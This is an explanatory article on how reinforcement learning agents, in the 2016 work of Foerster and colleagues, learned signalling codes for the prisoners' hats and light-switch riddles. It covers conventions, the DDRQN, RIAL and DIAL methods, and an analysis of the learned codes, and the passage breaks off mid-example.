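# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Communicate Through Actions in Cooperative Riddles

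## Two prisoners' riddles and the codes that solve them

In a cooperative task, several agents work towards one result and share one reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a card player, a robot or a computer program. Each agent usually has private information, meaning facts that it has observed and its partners have not. A team does best when its members pool what they have observed. They can do this easily over a message channel, such as a radio link, which carries symbols between agents and has no other effect on the task. Many tasks have no such channel, so an agent can inform its partners only through its moves in the task. It chooses an action that lets a partner who sees it, or who later finds its effects, work out something the agent has observed. This is signalling by action, which many researchers call implicit communication.

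Such signals need a protocol, or code, which is a rule for how senders choose signals and how receivers respond to them. People usually agree on protocols by talking. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained programs that found codes by trial and error for small versions of two well-known riddles about prisoners. Both riddles had already been used as interview questions at companies like Google and Goldman Sachs, and puzzle-solvers had worked out good codes for them by hand.

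### The hats riddle

An executioner lines up 100 prisoners in single file and puts a red or blue hat on each head. Each prisoner can see only the hats in front of them. Starting from the back, the executioner asks each prisoner in turn for the colour of their own hat, and they may answer only "red" or "blue". The others hear every answer, but a prisoner who answers wrongly is killed silently, so they don't learn which answers were right. The prisoners may confer the night before.

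The prisoner at the back can see 99 hats and the one at the front can see none. If the executioner chose each hat's colour by coin toss and everyone guesses, about 50 survive. The prisoners can do better by pairing off. The rear member of each pair names the colour of the hat directly in front, and the forward member repeats it. The rear member's answer is both a guess about their own hat and a message to their partner. All 50 forward members live, and so do half of the rear members on average, which makes 75.

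The best code saves 99 prisoners for certain. The prisoner at the back counts the blue hats in view and answers "blue" if the number is even, "red" if it is odd. A protocol that uses a two-valued signal to show whether a count is even or odd is called a parity code. Each later prisoner counts the blue hats still in view and adds the number of "blue" answers heard since the first one. If the total matches the parity the first prisoner announced, the later prisoner's own hat is red. Otherwise, it is blue.

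Take four prisoners whose hats, from back to front, are red, blue, blue and red.

| Prisoner | Own hat | Blue hats in view | "Blue" answers heard after the first | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (back) | red | 2 | none yet | "blue", for even |
| Second | blue | 1 | 0 | "blue" |
| Third | blue | 0 | 1 | "blue" |
| Fourth (front) | red | 0 | 2 | "red" |

The second prisoner has heard that the first saw an even number of blue hats, but sees only one, and so must be wearing another. The third sees no blue hats and has heard one prisoner correctly claim to wear one. That makes only one blue hat so far, an odd number, so the third prisoner's hat must also be blue. The fourth sees no hats but has heard two such claims, which already make an even number, and so answers "red".

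The first prisoner, whose hat was red, dies for saying "blue". No plan could have guaranteed that prisoner's survival. As the puzzle post *A hat game 1* (2012) points out, nobody can see the first hat, so changing its colour would not change what any prisoner does. For the same reason, the code does not lower the first speaker's chance of survival, since any answer is right half the time. The post also notes that the trick is the same as the parity bit in computer science, an extra digit that records whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, which lets a reader restore a single missing digit.

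The first prisoner says "blue" to mean that an even number of blue hats lie ahead, while the others say it to mean that their own hat is blue. A guard who did not know the code would take the four answers for one wrong guess followed by three correct ones.

### The switch riddle

In the second riddle, 100 prisoners sit in isolated cells. Every day the warden picks one at random, possibly the same one as the day before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may flip the switch. The prisoner may also announce that all 100 prisoners have been in the room. If the announcement is true, everybody goes free, and if it is false, everybody dies. The prisoners can plan together only before the first day. The light is assumed to be off at the start.

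Each prisoner's private information is when they visited the room and what they found there. The light can store one bit of this information, on or off, which the next visitor may overwrite. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu, in *Verifying One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, treat the puzzle as a case study in how knowledge changes, because the prisoners learn by observing and their actions also change what others will observe. The switch is close to being a message channel, since the light's only purpose is to inform. But flipping it is still a move in the game, available only to the prisoner in the room, who cannot choose who will see the result.

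The standard solution gives one prisoner the job of counting. Dehaye, Ford and Segerman, in *One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, call this prisoner the Countess and imagine that each of the others has one token to leave in the room. An ordinary prisoner turns the light on the first time they find it off, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. Only the counter turns the light off, adding one to a running total each time. When the total reaches 99, the counter knows that all 100 prisoners have been in the room and can safely make the announcement. If the prisoners don't know whether the light starts on or off, Kane and Kominers (2020), in *Prisoners, Rooms, and Lightswitches*, have each ordinary prisoner turn it on twice and the counter wait for a total of 198. A light that was on at the start can add one false count, but the other 197 still prove that all 99 ordinary prisoners have visited,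 because 98 of them could add at most 196.

How long does this take? Song, in *100 Prisoners and A light Bulb*, splits the process into alternating waits, using the rule that an event with a daily chance of p takes 1/p days to arrive on average. Let there be n prisoners, of whom k still have to signal. With the light off, the wait for one of those k lasts n/k days on average. With the light on, only the counter can move things along, and that wait lasts n days. There are n − 1 rounds, with k falling from n − 1 to 1, so the expected total is

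n(n − 1) + n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) days.

For 100 prisoners, the two parts are 9,900 and about 518 days, which add up to roughly 10,418 days, or 28.5 years. About 95 per cent of that time is spent waiting for one particular prisoner to come and read the light. Getting every prisoner into the room at least once takes only 100(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 days. For three prisoners, the two parts are 6 and 4.5 days, for a total of 10.5.

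Other protocols show how much depends on the code. The prisoners could cut the calendar into blocks of 100 days and use the light to record whether anybody has come twice in the current block. A block without a repeat proves that all 100 have visited. This needs no counter and it is perfectly safe, but Song puts the expected wait at about 10⁴⁴ days. Van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues (2017) describe a protocol in which all prisoners follow one identical rule, sometimes leaving tokens and sometimes collecting them. In a simulation it freed them after 1,613 years on average. (The same article gives 24.5 years for the counter protocol, which the sum above shows to be too low.)

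Majerech (2022), in *100 prisoners and a lightbulb*, reports strategies that average fewer than 3,390 days. They use several collectors, and a lit bulb stands for one token on some days and for two or four on others, which works because all the prisoners can count the days. For three prisoners, Majerech's best strategy averages 5.5 days. This equals the average time it takes for all three to visit, 3(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), so the code adds no delay for a group this small.

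Under the counter protocol, a lit bulb means that a prisoner whom the counter has not yet counted has been in the room. Only the counter needs to know this. An ordinary prisoner who has not yet signalled must wait to do so if the bulb is lit, and one who has already signalled ignores it.

### Why the prisoners need a meeting

The choice of "blue" for even numbers in the hats riddle is arbitrary. The first prisoner could instead say "red" for even and "blue" for odd, and the others would still all be saved as long as they read it that way. In the example with four hats, the reversed code would also have saved the first prisoner, but only by luck. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built a theory around such situations, which he called coordination problems. The people involved want much the same outcome, more than one combination of actions would achieve it, and each person's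 best choice depends on what the others will do. A familiar example is drivers choosing which side of the road to use.

On Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity in how a group handles a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the conditions. Everyone conforms and expects the rest to conform, everyone has about the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions, and everyone prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that everyone would prefer to follow if nearly all the others followed it. This last condition makes a convention arbitrary. Lewis also requires all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

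Lewis applied the idea to signals. In the simplest version, described in *Convention for One* (2026), a sender observes which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver who sees only the signal then picks one of two acts. Both gain if the act fits the state. Either signal can go with either state, as long as both players use the same assignment. The first two prisoners in the hats riddle play almost this game. The states are "even" and "odd", the signals are the two colour words, and the act is the second prisoner's answer, which also depends on the hats that prisoner can see.

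Suppose the prisoners fail to agree on a code, and each privately adopts one of the two parity codes and follows it consistently. Each prisoner after the first then answers wrongly exactly when their code differs from that of the person directly behind them. If all 99 listeners share the reversed code, only the second prisoner dies because of the mismatch, since that wrong answer shifts the running count by one and cancels the misreading for everyone further forward. If only one prisoner in the middle of the line uses a different code from the rest, that prisoner and the next one die. If all of them choose their codes by tossing a coin, each listener survives with probability one half, which is no better than guessing. The parity code is therefore a convention in the relevant sense, a protocol that works because the partners share it, though another would have worked as well.

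The prisoners in the switch riddle have more to agree on. Any of the 100 prisoners could be the counter, and either position of the switch could be the signal, which makes 200 versions of one protocol. (If "off" is the signal, the first visitor has to turn the light on first.) The protocol fails if the prisoners mix versions. With two self-appointed counters, only 98 people ever signal, so neither counter reaches 99 and nobody is ever released. With no counter, the first ordinary visitor turns the light on and it stays on for good. The choice of position is arbitrary, and published descriptions of the puzzle differ on it. In Song's description of the 100-day blocks, a lit bulb means that nobody has come twice so far, while in Dehaye and colleagues' description of the same scheme, it means that somebody has.

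Even a person acting alone can need a convention. *Convention for One* gives the example of Kate, who wakes at night, takes a pill and later cannot remember whether she took it. She starts tipping over the medicine bottle after taking the pill. She uses the bottle to pass information to her later self, as the prisoners use the light to pass information to each other. She could just as easily have chosen the opposite rule. A visitor who didn't know her rule would see only that the bottle had fallen over, not that she had taken the pill.

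People arrive at a shared convention in several ways. Lewis considers explicit agreement the most effective, since people who have discussed a plan know what to expect of each other, and know that the others know it too. When they cannot talk, they may rely on precedent, doing what worked last time, or on salience, choosing whatever stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. In the parity code, neither colour stands out as the word for an even number, which is why the prisoners in the riddle get a night to confer.

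### Agreement through reward

Programs that learn these tasks from scratch have no such night. Their designers specify the task and the reward, and leave the meaning of every action open. The usual formal description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In one line of notation it is

(S, A₁ … Aₙ, P, r, O₁ … Oₙ, γ).

S is the set of possible world states, and Aₘ is the set of actions available to agent m. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. All n agents receive the same numerical reward, r. Oₘ is what agent m can observe, generally only part of the state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that selects its next action using only its own past observations and actions. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest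 expected total reward.

Foerster and colleagues write both riddles in essentially this form. In the hats riddle, an agent observes the answers already given and the hats in front of it, then answers "red" or "blue". The reward at the end is the number of correct answers. In the switch riddle, the state consists of the position of the switch, who is in the room and who has been there before. An agent observes whether it is in the room and, if so, whether the switch is on or off. It can then choose "On", "Off", "Tell" or "None". The team receives a reward of 1 for a correct "Tell", -1 for a false one, and 0 for anything else.

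In the hats riddle, the first speaker has a one-half chance of being right whatever it says, so an agent rewarded only for its own answer would have no reason to inform the others. The shared reward gives it a reason because it counts everybody's correct answers.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. Many of these methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards discounted by γ. After each step, Q-learning moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random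 one in case it turns out to be better. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes the estimates, so there is no need for a table with an entry for every possible situation.

An ordinary network responds only to its present input, which is not enough for the switch riddle because the counter has to remember a total and the others have to remember whether they have already signalled. A recurrent network solves this by passing a summary of its inputs so far from each step to the next. This memory gives an agent a basis for beliefs, which are probability distributions over the facts it cannot observe. In self-play, agents train together or are tested with the partners they trained with, so each agent's policy can adapt to the others' habits.

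Agents can then settle on a code through reward instead of at a meeting. In a line of two prisoners, the rear prisoner sees only the front prisoner's hat. Under the parity code, the rear prisoner says "blue" when that hat is red, because zero blue hats is an even number. The reversed code has the rear prisoner name the hat's colour truthfully. Both codes earn 1.5 correct answers on average, although an observer would find the truthful one natural and the other perverse. The pair averages 1 if the front prisoner ignores what it hears, and 0.5 if the two use opposite codes.

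Early in training the rear agent's answers are close to random, but by chance it may say "blue" slightly more often when the front hat is red. A front agent that tries answering the opposite of what it hears then does slightly better than guessing, and learning strengthens the habit. Once the front agent responds this way, the rear agent earns more reward by following its own pattern more consistently. Eventually one code takes over, and which one depends on the chance pattern in the early answers. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached a similar conclusion about signalling games in evolving populations, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, chance facts about the players' initial tendencies determine which signalling convention emerges.

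Such agents need no common knowledge, and perhaps nothing that should be called an expectation, so their codes may not be conventions under Lewis's full definition. The codes are still arbitrary solutions to a coordination problem, which *Convention for One* identifies as the core of that definition.

Parity codes are harder to learn in longer lines. With three or more prisoners and random hats, the first answer under a parity code carries no information about any single hat on its own. "Blue" is equally likely whether the second prisoner's hat is red or blue. The answer helps only a listener who already combines it correctly with every hat in view and every answer heard. The first speaker gets no reward for announcing parity until such a listener exists, and listeners get no reward for learning to combine this information until the first speaker announces parity. The small accidents that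 start a code between two prisoners are much less help to ten.

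## 2016: deep Q-learning agents solve small versions of the riddles

Foerster and colleagues trained lines of up to 20 prisoners on the hats riddle and teams of three or four on the switch riddle. The programs did not link colour words or switch positions to any facts about the other prisoners, so the teams learned any code they used during training. The researchers named their method deep distributed recurrent Q-networks (DDRQN). Deep Q-learning with a recurrent network had been developed for single agents, and DDRQN adapts it to a group whose members all learn at the same time.

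### One network for the whole team

The plainest way to train a team is to give every agent its own recurrent Q-network and let each learn as if the others were part of the scenery. Foerster and colleagues call this the naive method and use it for comparison. DDRQN trains a single network instead. For agent m at step t, the network estimates

Q(oₜ, hₜ₋₁, m, aₜ₋₁, a; θ),

the Q-value of taking action a now. Here oₜ is what the agent observes, hₜ₋₁ is its recurrent memory of the earlier steps, m is its index number, aₜ₋₁ is its own previous action, and θ stands for the network's weights.

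Training runs in episodes, each a complete play of the riddle. Every agent starts an episode with a blank memory and, at each step, picks a random action with probability ε. After the episode, the algorithm works back from the last step to the first. For each agent and step, it computes the target, the value that Q-learning moves the old estimate towards. At the last step, the target is the reward alone. The algorithm squares the difference between each target and the network's estimate for the chosen action, adds up the resulting corrections over all agents and steps, and adjusts θ once.

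The estimates inside the targets come from a second copy of the network that lags behind the first. In the switch riddle, each update moves the copy's weights 1 per cent of the way towards θ. With only one network, every update towards a target would also shift that target.

DDRQN differs from the naive method in three features, all motivated by having several learners that sometimes act at random. An agent that explores cannot work out its past actions from its observations alone. For example, a prisoner may flip the switch in a random move even though its estimates favoured leaving it alone, and a memory built only from observations would not record the flip. The network therefore receives the agent's last action as an input.

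All agents also use the same weights, which is called parameter sharing. They can still behave differently because they observe different things and so build up different memories. The index number lets the network treat prisoners differently, which a rule such as "prisoner 1 does the counting" would require. Sharing leaves far fewer weights to learn, and every episode trains the network from every prisoner's position.

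Finally, Foerster and colleagues turned off experience replay, in which deep Q-learning normally stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Replay helps a single agent because it reuses experience and avoids training on long runs of similar steps. In a team, the stored steps become outdated as the other agents learn. Suppose that early in training a lit bulb usually meant that one prisoner had visited, and that the agents have since come to use it for two. The old records still pair a lit bulb with the results of the earlier usage, so an agent that trains on them learns to misread its current partners. The agent's recurrent memory does not prevent this, because it starts blank in every episode and the partners' habits change between episodes.

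That remedy was blunt. Foerster (2018) describes a better one in the doctoral thesis *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which is to attach a "fingerprint" to each stored record. The fingerprint shows when the record was collected and how randomly the agents were acting then. This lets a network distinguish experience with its partners' old habits from experience with their present ones.

### Training a line of prisoners

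In the hats riddle each agent acts only once, so the recurrent parts of the network process the line of prisoners rather than a series of time steps. One part processes the answers heard so far, one at a time, and another does the same for the hats in view. The network combines their outputs to estimate the value of saying "red" and of saying "blue". Because it takes in colours one at a time, the same network can handle lines of different lengths. It also receives the agent's position and n, the length of the line.

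Exploration is awkward here because each prisoner who follows a parity code relies on earlier answers. Once a team has mastered the code, a random slip reduces its correct answers by at most two, because the next prisoner's resulting mistake cancels the slip for everyone further forward.

Randomness does more harm before the team has a code. Take the prisoner at the front of a line of ten, who needs the first answer and also the eight that follow it. If each of those eight speakers has probability q of naming their own hat correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the front prisoner's count comes out right with probability

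½(1 + (2q − 1)⁸).

This is about 58 per cent when speakers are right 90 per cent of the time, and barely better than chance when they are right 70 per cent of the time. Only the second prisoner can use a parity announcement immediately, because nobody has spoken in between.

A second 2016 paper, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues), describes a further obstacle. When a receiver fails to act on a useful signal, the sender learns to stop sending it.

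Two techniques eased the problem in the hats experiments. The first was to explore less in longer lines. For n prisoners, the exploration rate was ε = 1 − 0.5^(1/n), which is about 6.7 per cent for ten prisoners and 3.4 per cent for twenty. At this rate (1 − ε)ⁿ is one half, so half of all episodes contain no random picks, however long the line. With a fixed rate of 5 per cent, only 36 per cent of episodes with 20 prisoners would contain no random picks, and fewer than 1 per cent with 100.

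The other technique was a curriculum, or training on easy cases before hard ones. The agents began with short lines, and the maximum length increased each time their performance came close to the best possible. The program chose the length of each practice line at random up to that maximum, with a probability inversely proportional to how far the team still fell short on that length, so the lengths it had nearly mastered came up most often. A speaker and a listener are much more likely to hit on matching behaviour by accident when the line is short. Because one network handles every length, training on longer lines can build on what it learned from shorter ones.

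### Near-perfect scores from an unread code

Foerster and colleagues first tested a line of ten. They compared DDRQN with the hand-made parity strategy, which gets 9.5 answers right on average, and with ordinary Q-learning that keeps a separate table for each agent. An agent in a line of ten sees or hears nine colours, so its table needs entries for 2⁹ = 512 situations, and learning about one situation doesn't help it with the others. A line of 20 requires entries for 524,288 situations. Over ten runs, DDRQN did far better than table-based Q-learning and came near the parity strategy. A version without parameter sharing did clearly worse. The other two features played no part in this riddle, since an agent that acts only once has no previous action to remember.

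With the curriculum, DDRQN performed well on lines of 3 to 20 prisoners. A high score shows that information is passing along the line, but the agents could be using many different codes to pass it. To find out whether they had discovered parity, Foerster and colleagues measured how often the first prisoner's answer correctly gave the parity of the hats in view.

| Prisoners in line | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
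|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer agrees with parity | 100% | 100% | 79.6% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

For lines of three and five, the first prisoner's answer always matches the parity code. Foerster and colleagues call the encoding almost perfect for eight as well, but that overstates the result. A first speaker who announced parity 59 per cent of the time and tossed a coin otherwise would score the same. At 12 and above, the agreement is about what chance gives for a two-valued answer. A team using the reversed parity code would have scored close to zero, so the first prisoner's answer in these longer lines gives practically no information, even in reverse, about whether the number of blue hats is odd or even.

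Yet these teams came close to the best possible score. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the teams had learned a different, distributed solution. They believe that many of the prisoners, not just the first, were passing on information about other people's hats through their answers. This conjecture about the kind of code leaves open which hats an answer described and how listeners combined what they heard.

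One code that would fit both findings splits a line of 20 into two groups of ten. The rearmost prisoner in each group announces the parity of the number of blue hats among the nine ahead in that group. On average, 19 prisoners answer correctly, against 19.5 under the full parity code. The first answer matches the parity for all 19 visible hats half the time, because the other group is equally likely to have an odd or even number of blue hats. Codes with smaller groups would score slightly lower but might be easier to learn, since each listener would depend on fewer earlier answers. It is unknown whether the trained agents used a code like this, but one way to check would be to compare the first answer with the parity of different stretches of the line.

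Public accounts of the work were less clear about this than the results were. In the University of Oxford's *AI solves a version of the 100 hat riddle*, Jakob Foerster said that the agents had discovered the known optimal strategy for the hats riddle, but the agreement figures support this only for short lines. IBTimes UK's *Google's AI neural network robot so smart it has solved a puzzle* reported that the system had modelled all 100 prisoners, although the longest line in the experiments had 20. The same article repeats a franker remark that Foerster made to New Scientist, "We don't yet fully understand what the solutions are". His co-author Yannis Assael said in the Oxford announcement that the next challenge was to understand the learned protocols more deeply.

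### Six days with a light switch

The switch riddle has no time limit, so the warden can go on picking prisoners for years. To keep computation manageable, Foerster and colleagues stopped each episode after 4n − 6 days for n prisoners, or six days for three prisoners and ten for four.

This limit makes the standard counter method a poor choice. With three prisoners, the method takes 10.5 days on average and has a 122/729 chance, or about 17 per cent, of finishing within six. A team using it would never make a false announcement, but it would usually run out of time and score nothing.

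A much cruder plan does better. Under the rule "tell on the last day", the prisoners ignore the light, and whoever is in the room on the final day announces that everyone has been there. If all six days allow a visit, the chance that this is true is

1 − 3(2/3)⁶ + 3(1/3)⁶ = 540/729 ≈ 0.74.

The second term subtracts the cases in which a particular prisoner never visited. This subtracts the cases with two absentees twice, so the third term adds them back once. A true announcement scores 1 and a false one scores −1, so the rule averages about 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 per episode, compared with 0.17 for the counter method.

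The best conceivable player, which Foerster and colleagues call the oracle, sees the full state of the game and announces only when all three prisoners have visited. It earns 0.74 on average, because in the remaining 26 per cent of episodes somebody has still not visited when time runs out. Blind announcement thus achieves 65 per cent of the highest possible score. (These values leave out discounting. The agents trained with γ = 0.95, which makes an early announcement worth more than a late one.)

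With three prisoners, DDRQN reached the oracle's level. It beat both the last-day rule and the naive method, again over ten runs.

Beating the last-day rule does not quite prove that the agents were signalling. If the prisoner in the room on day 6 was also there on at least four of the first five days, at most one other person can have visited, so the announcement would be false. These cases have a probability of 11/243. A prisoner with a memory could stay silent in them and raise the team's value from 0.48 to about 0.53 without using the light.

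Foerster and colleagues ran a better test by training the same kind of team with the switch disabled. The two teams improved together for about 3,500 episodes. Then their scores diverged, and only the team with a working switch went on to beat the last-day rule. At first the agents were presumably learning things that do not depend on the light, such as when an announcement is worth the risk. After the scores diverged, the agents with a working switch were also getting information from it. Only prisoners change the switch, so this information must have come from an earlier visitor's action. It could in principle have been a prisoner's note to itself, like the medicine bottle that Kate tips over. The disabled-switch test is not enough to rule this out, but we can do so from the code that the agents learned.

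### The code of three prisoners

To read the code, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes from the trained team and built a decision tree that reproduces an optimal strategy. From day 2 on, its rules come to this:

| Day | Has this visitor been before? | Light on entry | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | makes no difference | set it to off |
| 2 | no | makes no difference | set it to on |
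| 3 or later | yes | makes no difference | leave it alone |
| 3 or later | no | off | turn it on |
| 3 or later | no | on | announce |

After day 2, "off" means that one prisoner has visited the room and "on" means that two have. Three needs no signal, because the third prisoner to arrive ends the game. The switch's position after day 1 carries no information, because everybody knows that exactly one prisoner has visited by then. The visitor on day 2 can set the light correctly just by remembering whether they also visited on day 1.

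Suppose the warden picks Ann on days 1 and 2, Ben on day 3, Ann again on day 4 and Cal on day 5. On day 2, Ann sets the light to "off" to show that only one prisoner has visited. Ben, on his first visit, finds the light off, so he knows he is the second visitor and turns it on. Ann leaves it alone on day 4. Cal, also on his first visit, finds it on, concludes that he is the third visitor and announces that all three have visited.

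Only newcomers act on the light in this code. Returning prisoners ignore it, so they cannot use it to leave notes for themselves. In the Oxford announcement, co-author Nando de Freitas described the prisoners as using the switch to signal that they had already been in the room. The signal in the decision tree is more specific, because the light shows how many different prisoners have visited so far, though not which ones.

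This code is also much faster than the counter method. The announcement comes on the day the last of the three prisoners first enters the room, so no player could make a true announcement sooner. Without a time limit, the code would take 5.5 days on average, which matches the best figure Majerech reports for three prisoners. No prisoner acts as a counter, and all three follow the same rules, although the index number would have allowed them to take different roles. A network shared by all the prisoners may learn common rules more easily than separate roles, but the experiment did not test this.

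The prisoners do have to remember whether they have been in the room and keep track of the day. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues stress that in the original puzzle, if all the prisoners know there is exactly one visit a day, they can use protocols that would otherwise be impossible. Here the visitor on day 2 knows from the date that only one person has come before, and later visitors know that the light now has a meaning. Someone who saw the bulb but did not know the date could not distinguish a meaningless "on" after day 1 from a later "on" that means two prisoners have visited.

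In tests with three prisoners, Foerster and colleagues also removed the method's three features one at a time. The results show how much each feature contributed to learning this code.

| Change to DDRQN | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate networks in place of parameter sharing | Agents essentially unable to learn the task |
| No last action among the inputs | Little or no better than "tell on the last day" |
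| Experience replay switched on | Short of the best score even after 50,000 episodes |

Without last actions, the agents scored no higher than a team can with no signalling, so they were getting little if any use from the light. Training with replay did less damage. That team improved but never became perfect, as one would expect if it kept learning outdated readings of the switch from old records.

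### Four prisoners and one bit

The scheme fails with four prisoners. A newcomer may now be preceded by one, two or three others, and the light has only two positions, so at least two of these counts must share a position. Knowing the day resolves this ambiguity only at first. The count is one after day 1 and either one or two after day 2, which a single bit can record, but after day 3 it may be one, two or three.

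The prisoners cannot use the light only to show whether three of them have visited, even though that is all a newcomer needs to know before making the announcement. The third prisoner to visit would have to change the light but could not know to do so, because it would look the same whether one prisoner had come before or two.

The trained agents usually used "on" to mean that two prisoners had visited and "off" to mean three, which left no position for one. This is a reasonable gamble, because the chance that the same prisoner was chosen on all of the first three days is 1/16, and it falls to 1/256 after five days. Foerster and colleagues report that under this code the fourth prisoner to arrive always made the announcement, but that the team made false announcements about 5 per cent of the time.

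Such an error could arise if Ann visits on days 1, 2 and 3 and leaves the light on, the closest available signal to "one visitor". Ben comes on day 4, takes the light to mean that two people have visited, counts himself as the third and turns it off. Cal comes on day 5, takes "off" to mean three, and announces that all four have visited, although Dee has not left her cell. A code that always treated one visitor as two from day 3 on would make this kind of mistake in about 6 per cent of episodes, close to the reported rate.

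With ten days, the oracle scores about 0.78 on average and the last-day rule about 0.56, or 72 per cent of the oracle's score. DDRQN clearly beat the rule in most of the ten runs, and its final performance approached 90 per cent of the oracle's. If false announcements end 5 per cent of episodes, they account for much of the remaining gap. Each one loses the team a point, as well as the point it might still have earned. In total, these losses would equal 6 to 13 per cent of the oracle's score. In some of the other runs, the team did not do significantly better than the last-day rule, so a useful code did not always emerge.

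The prisoners in the original riddle would never accept this code, because a false announcement kills them all and they have time to wait. The agents had ten days. A false announcement lost them only as much reward as a true one gained, and they got no reward if nobody made an announcement. The counter method is always right, but it would have needed 19 days on average, so it would usually have run out of time. A code that was occasionally wrong was therefore worth more to the agents.

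### Agreement inside one set of weights

Foerster and colleagues tried the switch riddle with teams of up to four agents and left larger teams for future work. In the hats riddle, they used lines of up to 20 agents but could identify the code only in the shorter ones. In both riddles, they could completely read only the codes of the smallest teams. The experiments therefore show that reward can produce a working code in small teams, and that researchers can sometimes read it.

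Parameter sharing also limits the result. The trained agents act separately and exchange only what the riddle allows, so they do communicate in the sense that matters for the task. But they are copies of one network, so if it learns to treat a lit bulb as "two", every prisoner does the same, both when setting the switch and when finding it. The prisoners in the riddle need their meeting because each might otherwise adopt a different code. Sharing parameters removes most of that danger before training begins, and the three prisoners learned almost nothing without sharing.

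Separate networks did learn the three-prisoner task in the second 2016 paper by Foerster and colleagues, in which the light became a message channel. With four prisoners, separate networks that learned by Q-learning alone could not beat a team with no communication. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it is for agents to learn the same protocol independently.

Later research continued to use the riddle. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021) used the three-prisoner version to compare how much experience different algorithms need. The paper used communication tasks because each agent's beliefs in them depend directly on the other agents' policies, which gives an algorithm more possibilities to search. The software library presented in *JaxMARL* (2023) included the switch riddle as a simple environment for debugging.

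## 2016: the light switch becomes a message channel

In their first version of the switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues treated "On" and "Off" as ordinary actions alongside "Tell" and "None". In a second paper later in 2016, they modeled the switch as a one-bit message. The prisoner in the room chooses between "None" and "Tell" and separately sends a 0 or a 1, which only the next day's visitor receives. To leave the light alone, a prisoner now sends the same bit they received.

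These messages don't directly affect the world or the reward, so the light has become a message channel. The prisoners still pass a single bit, but the agents have less to discover. In the first version, they had to learn that flipping a switch, which earns no reward in itself, could inform a partner. Now the designers give each network one output just for sending information and one input just for receiving it, though the agents still have to settle what 0 and 1 mean.

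The switch riddle still works after this change because the light was only ever used to communicate. The hats riddle, which does not appear in the second paper, would lose its point because a prisoner's answer in that riddle is both a guess and a signal.

Even with a ready-made channel, the agents have an enormous number of policies to search. Each day a prisoner observes one of three things: a cell, the room with a 0, or the room with a 1. By day t there are 3ᵗ possible histories, and for each one a policy picks one of four combinations of action and message. Over ten days, this gives a single prisoner 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, a number with more than 53,000 digits. A team of four has that number to the fourth power. (The count includes choices for prisoners in their cells, who can really only do nothing. Leaving those out cuts the exponent by a third.)

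### Messages as a second kind of action

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) is the simpler of the paper's two methods. Each agent's recurrent network takes in the agent's observation, the incoming message, and the agent's last action and message. The network outputs one set of Q-values for choosing a task action and another for choosing a message.

Keeping actions and messages in separate sets reduces the number of outputs in larger tasks. An agent with ten actions and 16 possible messages needs 26 outputs, rather than 160 with one for each combination. The switch riddle needs four outputs either way.

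RIAL trains both sets of Q-values on the team's reward, without experience replay, so for this riddle it is close to DDRQN with the list of four actions split in two. The agents can share one network or each have their own.

A sender trained this way learns how the episode turned out, but not whether the receiver understood the message or how a different one would have helped. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with face-to-face conversation, where a listener's expression quickly shows speakers whether they were understood.

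### Sending the receiver's error back to the sender

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) supplies that feedback. Neural networks learn from gradients, which give the amount by which an error would change if some number in the network changed slightly. The usual procedure, backpropagation, computes gradients by working backwards through a network's connections. DIAL continues the calculation from one agent's network into another's:

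1. The sender's network produces Q-values for "None" and "Tell", and also a real number, m. The program uses the Q-values to pick an action but passes m on without any selection.
2. The program adds random Gaussian noise to m, normally with a standard deviation σ of 2. It then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
3. The next visitor's network takes in this number and estimates its own Q-values. When the episode ends, the program computes the errors in those estimates, as in ordinary Q-learning.
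4. Working back from the last day to the first, the program calculates how each message affected the receiver's error, and adjusts the sender's weights to reduce it. The calculation also covers later errors, because one message can influence the next.

After training, a hard threshold replaces the noise and the logistic function. The prisoner sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. The team therefore exchanges single bits, as the riddle requires, and needs no gradients.

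In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out that a continuous connection effectively turns several agents into one large network. With discrete messages and reward alone, as in RIAL, each agent has to treat the others as part of its environment. They consider this what makes such a simulation genuinely "multi-agent". On their view, DIAL's prisoners never have to reach an agreement, because they train as parts of one network and the program separates them afterwards.

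### Why parity defeats trial and error

Foerster and colleagues use a small game to show what the gradient adds. Agent 1 sees a digit s₁ and agent 2 sees a digit s₂, each 0 or 1 at random. Agent 1 sends one bit. Agent 2 then picks an action a, which is 1 or 2, and the team receives

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a).

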